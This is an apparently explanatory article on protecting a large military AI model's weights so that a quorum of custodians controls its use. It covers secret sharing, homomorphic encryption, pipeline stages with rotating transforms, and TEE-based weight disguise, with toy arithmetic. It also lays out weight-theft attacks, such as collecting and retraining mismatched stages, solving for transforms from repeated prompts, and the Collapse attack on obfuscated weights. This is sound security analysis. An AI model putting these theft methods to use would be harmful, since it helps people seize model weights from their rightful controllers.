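wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

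For *w* = 2, *x* = 5, *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, the product *c* = *ab* is 21, or 4 modulo 17. The parties reveal *w* − *a* = −5, or 12 modulo 17, and *x* − *b* = 2. The formula gives 4 + 36 + 14 + 24 = 78, or 10 modulo 17. Each party can compute its own share of this result, and the random *a* and *b* hide the weight and the input. The parties need new random numbers for every multiplication, because using the same *a* twice would reveal the difference between two weights.

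ReLU takes more messages, since the parties must compute whether a number is negative without learning the number or the answer. The best-known test on a language model of useful size is PUMA, which splits the weights and the user's data among three computers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that PUMA needs about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and that most tests stop at much smaller models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system running on CPUs, and 60 GB and 285 GB of messages for two earlier systems.

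GPUs have made MPC much faster, at least for small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers with one Blackwell GPU each took about 3 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a model with roughly 340 million parameters. That was a quarter less time than the previous best system took. But BERT doesn't generate text, and by default FuseFSS treats the weights as public and hides only the user's data.

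### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer do all the arithmetic without being able to read the numbers. A toy scheme for single bits shows how. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit, the key holder adds a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number, the noise:

1 → 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714

0 → 5 × 101 + 4 + 0 = 509

To decrypt, the key holder divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd. The sum of the two ciphertexts is 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11. That is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, which matches 1 + 0. Their product is 363,426, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even, so the product decrypts to 0, which matches 1 × 0.

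The noise grows with each multiplication. The remainders started at 7 and 4, and the product's remainder is 28. Multiplying by 714 again would make it 196, which is more than 101, so the remainder would become 95 and the answer would be wrong. Real systems prevent this with bootstrapping, a slow operation that refreshes a ciphertext. Recent language-model systems mostly use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on long lists of numbers. It also allows only a limited number of multiplications before bootstrapping.

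To require a quorum, the custodians could hold shares of the decryption key while the army ran the encrypted model on its own machines. The model's answers would be encrypted, and only five custodians together could decrypt them. The custodians would have to check what they were decrypting, because the army could slightly alter an encrypted weight and submit it as an answer.

Homomorphic encryption can hide either the weights or the user's input (*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data*, 2025). Nearly all the recent work hides the input. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs all 32 layers of the model on a single H100, but the server has the weights in plaintext. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) spreads the same model over eight GPUs and also encrypts only the input.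 Encrypting the weights as well would be slower, because multiplying two ciphertexts requires a key switch, an extra step that isn't needed when multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext weight.

In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) report the fastest generation for this model, at under 100 seconds per token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system, AR-HE, that also chooses each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model. This would suit a quorum, because the custodians would have to decrypt only the finished answer. But AR-HE is far slower, with bootstrapping alone projected to take about 26 minutes per token for the 8-billion-parameter model.

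| System | Model | Hardware | Time | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Three computers | About 5 minutes per token | Weights and user's data |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA, 7 billion | CPUs | About 8 minutes per token | Weights from the user, user's data from the server |
| FuseFSS | BERT-large, 340 million | 2 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 3 seconds to read 128 tokens | User's data by default |
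| Cachemir | Llama 3, 8 billion | GPU | Under 100 seconds per token | User's data |
| TurboFHE | Llama 3, 8 billion | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens | User's data |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small, 124 million | H100 GPUs | 544 seconds per token | User's data |

An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so it could generate up to about 209 tokens per second with an ordinary 16 GB model. Homomorphic encryption, at 100 seconds per token, is around 20,000 times slower. The example model has 125 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. If the time grew in proportion, one token would take about three and a half hours, even with the weights left unencrypted.

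### Giving each custodian some of the layers

A much faster approach is to give each custodian a few complete layers in plaintext. Each custodian's computer passes its outputs to the next, and the last one produces a token. Developers already divide large models among chips this way, and call each group of layers a pipeline stage. If the example model were split into nine stages, each would be about 222 GB and would fit on a single Rubin GPU.

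*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes running a model without any party holding all the weights, for strangers who pool their computers to train a model and sell access to it. The business fails if anyone can copy the whole model. A cheat could copy one stage of the model, leave, rejoin under another name, and repeat this until they had every stage.

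Their defense makes stages from different times incompatible. Suppose the two-by-two layer W₁ is at the end of one stage. The next stage starts with a layer W₂ that multiplies the outputs 13 and 9 by 2 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 35. The two neighbors agree on a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹. One replaces W₁ with TW₁ and the other replaces W₂ with W₂T⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

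(W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁) = W₂W₁

They then delete T, and some time later they do the same with a new one. Here the first transform adds the second output to the first, and the next transform adds the first output to the second:

| Time | Rows of W₁ | Its outputs | W₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (2, 3) and (1, 4) | 13 and 9 | (2, 1) | 35 |
| After one transform | (3, 7) and (1, 4) | 22 and 9 | (2, −1) | 35 |
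| After two transforms | (3, 7) and (4, 11) | 22 and 31 | (3, −1) | 35 |

A thief who took W₁ after one transform and W₂ after two would get 3 × 22 − 9 = 57 instead of 35.

Neighbors know the latest T, so they could convert a stage by one time step. New participants must therefore wait two steps before they get a stage. In practice, the transforms are large random rotations and reflections, which keep rounding errors small. A nonlinear step between the two matrices would stop the transforms from canceling, so Long and colleagues place the boundaries where one matrix feeds directly into another and rewrite the normalization steps that would interfere.

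### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues tested the method on two small models while they were in use, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. With 4-byte numbers, both models predicted text as well after 10,000 transforms as before. With 2-byte numbers, rounding errors eventually ruined the models unless each participant kept a more precise copy of its stage on disk and transformed that copy instead. A transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to the Llama model's response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory use.

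Applying a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time. Three sizes of GPT-2 reached almost the same final loss with and without transforms. The experiments used the Muon optimizer because Adam averages squared gradients, and squaring removes the signs that a transform would need. All of these results came from simulations on single machines, so the overhead could be higher over a real network.

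The method also works in training, so it could keep the developer from ever having a plaintext copy of the weights, which the other methods here do not prevent. Nine custodians could train the model together from random starting weights, and no one would ever hold all the weights. For a large model, though, each custodian would need thousands of chips, far more hardware than it takes to keep a share of a key. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody could inspect the full weights of such a model or easily shut it down, which would make safety testing harder and could help people who want to host harmful systems.

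### Repairing mismatched stages

A thief might collect stages from different times and train the mismatched model until it works. Long and colleagues tried this with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The stitched model started no better than one with random weights. Repairing it to a perplexity of 20 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took roughly 80%.

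Having to pay for 60% of a training run would stop a small group, but an army that could pay that much could probably pay for the whole run. The test also made repair difficult for the thief because every layer was a separate stage. A large model divided among nine custodians would have only eight mismatched boundaries, with many intact layers between them, so repairing it might cost much less.

A thief can also work out the transforms without training. If the same prompt passes through the model twice, a thief who sees the numbers at a boundary both times can work out the transforms applied in between. In the small example, the outputs 22 and 9 became 22 and 31, and one more prompt would be enough to solve for the whole matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because participants in their network don't control which inputs reach them. In the quorum example, the army writes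 the prompts and can repeat them whenever it likes, but it would still need someone at the boundary to record the numbers.

### The assumption that nobody holds every stage

The transforms don't help if one coalition holds every stage at the same moment. Long and colleagues assume that this can't happen, because the model is so large that any attacker controls only a small fraction *p* of the computers. If there are *S* stages with *R* copies of each, and the network assigns them at random, the chance of holding all of them within three consecutive transforms is

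(1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ)ˢ

With 20 stages, ten copies of each and p = 0.1%, this is less than one in 10³⁰, so the thief has practically no chance even over a year of transforms every 30 seconds. At p = 10%, it is about 42%, so the thief would probably succeed within a few minutes.

With nine permanent custodians instead of thousands of anonymous computers, each custodian sees every transform used at its boundaries and can secretly keep them. If the second, fourth, sixth and eighth custodians did this, they would together have the transforms for all eight boundaries. The army could then steal the other five stages one at a time, over several years, and convert them to match.

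### Disguised weights on an ordinary chip

Other designs keep a small secret in a TEE and leave the heavy computation to an untrusted chip. They are meant for devices whose CPU has a TEE but whose accelerator doesn't. Running the whole model on the CPU is slow. *SpliTEE* (2026) found that small language models took about 14 times as long on a protected CPU as on the GPU, and 13 times as long on the same CPU without protection, so the protection itself accounts for little of the delay.

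SLIP, a design from Microsoft, splits each matrix into two unequal parts that add up to the original. A trusted computer keeps the part with the matrix's strongest patterns, which contain most of what the layer has learned but take perhaps a tenth of the arithmetic. The untrusted chip gets the other part.

The trusted computer also hides the inputs from the chip. Suppose the chip holds the matrix B from the earlier example, with rows (10, 6) and (12, 2), and the inputs are still 5 and 1. The trusted computer adds a random mask of 3 and 8 to the inputs and sends 8 and 9. The chip multiplies these by B and returns 15 and 12, modulo 17. The trusted computer has already multiplied B by the mask, which gives 10 and 1. It subtracts these and gets 5 and 11, the correct result for B. Then it adds the result from its own part, applies the nonlinear step and chooses a new mask for the next layer.

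Jain, Lokam and colleagues prove that a chip owner who follows the protocol learns nothing extra about the trusted part, however much computing power they have. Another version of the protocol detects wrong answers from an owner who cheats. The proof assumes that the chip's own part is of no real help in rebuilding the model, and they choose that part with a heuristic. Hiding the entire model by cryptographic obfuscation would avoid the assumption but is far too slow to be practical. They cite an estimate of 77 seconds to evaluate a single AND function on 32 bits.

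*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs much less communication. The TEE multiplies the weights by random matrices on both sides and puts the disguised model in ordinary memory. For each request, the TEE disguises the input, the GPU runs the whole model, and the TEE recovers the answer. This takes two exchanges with the TEE, regardless of the number of layers. Models up to the size of GPT-2 took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as they did without protection.

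These two designs would give custodians different roles. With SLIP, the trusted part could run on the custodians' servers, and the army would need those servers at every layer for every token. Amulet runs without any outside connection once the TEE has received the model. That would be convenient on a drone, but the custodians would take no part in later runs unless the TEE also required a fresh license.

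### Changing the disguise can help a thief

A completely random mask on the weights would be secure, but removing its effect would take the TEE as much computation as running the layer itself. Designers therefore use masks that take less computation to undo. They reorder a matrix's columns, rescale them, alter a few entries, or add a low-rank matrix. Many also change the mask regularly so that a thief can't study the same one for long.

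Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that these changes can make theft easier, because each disguise hides only some features of the weights and the next one hides different ones. Their attack, Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same matrix and combines what they reveal. It then matches the columns to the public model that the secret one was based on and does a small amount of fine-tuning.

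The tests covered five published schemes, including LoRO, TSQP and ArrowCloak, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen models averaged about 90% accuracy on classification tasks, compared with 91% when the thief had the undisguised weights and about 63% when the thief had only the public model. Properly encrypted copies don't have this weakness, because a thief learns nothing by comparing them.

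The study didn't test Amulet or SLIP. The last stage of the attack also needs a public base model, which a military model might not have, although the earlier stages work without one. Zhou, Li and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. It reduced the stolen models' accuracy to about 62%, but only against the existing attack, and they don't claim it would survive an attack designed to defeat it.

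### Using a divided model in war

A custodian who takes part in every run must always be reachable. If an enemy jams the connection, a drone that depends on the custodians' computers can't run its model. The army could put a small complete model on each drone and divide only the large model used to plan operations among the custodians, but the small models would then need some other protection.

Delay depends on where the pieces are. *FuseFSS* assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds on a wide-area network. Passing a token through nine custodians' data centers would then add 36 milliseconds, which allows up to about 28 tokens per second before counting the time for the arithmetic. Long and colleagues cite an earlier system, Petals, that reached 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model spread over volunteers' computers. That is fast enough to plan an operation but too slow to steer a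 drone around obstacles.

SLIP is much more sensitive to distance, because it needs an exchange at every layer. With 80 layers, the same 4 milliseconds add up to 320 milliseconds per token. If the army's chip were in the field and reached the custodians through a satellite link with a half-second delay, each token would take at least 40 seconds.

Dividing the layers also makes every custodian essential. If each has an 80% chance of responding in time, all nine will respond only about 13% of the time, compared with 98% for any five of nine. Giving each stage to several holders helps, but then the army has more people to corrupt. The table assumes that each holder independently has an 80% chance of responding and a 10% chance of being willing to hand over a stage:

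| Holders per stage | Every stage responds | The army can collect every stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 69% | 1 in 3 million |
| 3 | 93% | 1 in 130,000 |

If the custodians left their computers running and intervened only to stop the army, the model would be available much more of the time. With computers that each work 99.9% of the time, a single set of nine stages would be down for a little over three days a year. Any custodian could stop the model within seconds, which is faster than waiting for a daily license to expire, but so could an enemy who destroyed one data center.

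Collecting all nine stages looks far harder than finding five willing holders of a 5-of-9 key, which the army could do about once in 1,100 cases if each holder has the same 10% chance of being corrupted. But the army may not need all nine, because each stage is a readable piece of the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with most of the stages could keep them fixed and train the missing ones. Additive shares are safer in this respect, because eight of the nine shares reveal nothing about the weights.

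MPC systems make their own assumptions about collusion. In PUMA, any two of the three computers could rebuild the weights. *SecureRouter* assumes that everyone follows the protocol and at most tries to learn from the messages, which is optimistic if the parties include an army planning a coup. Holders can also pool their pieces outside the system without starting a run, so the other custodians would not receive a request they could refuse or see a log entry.
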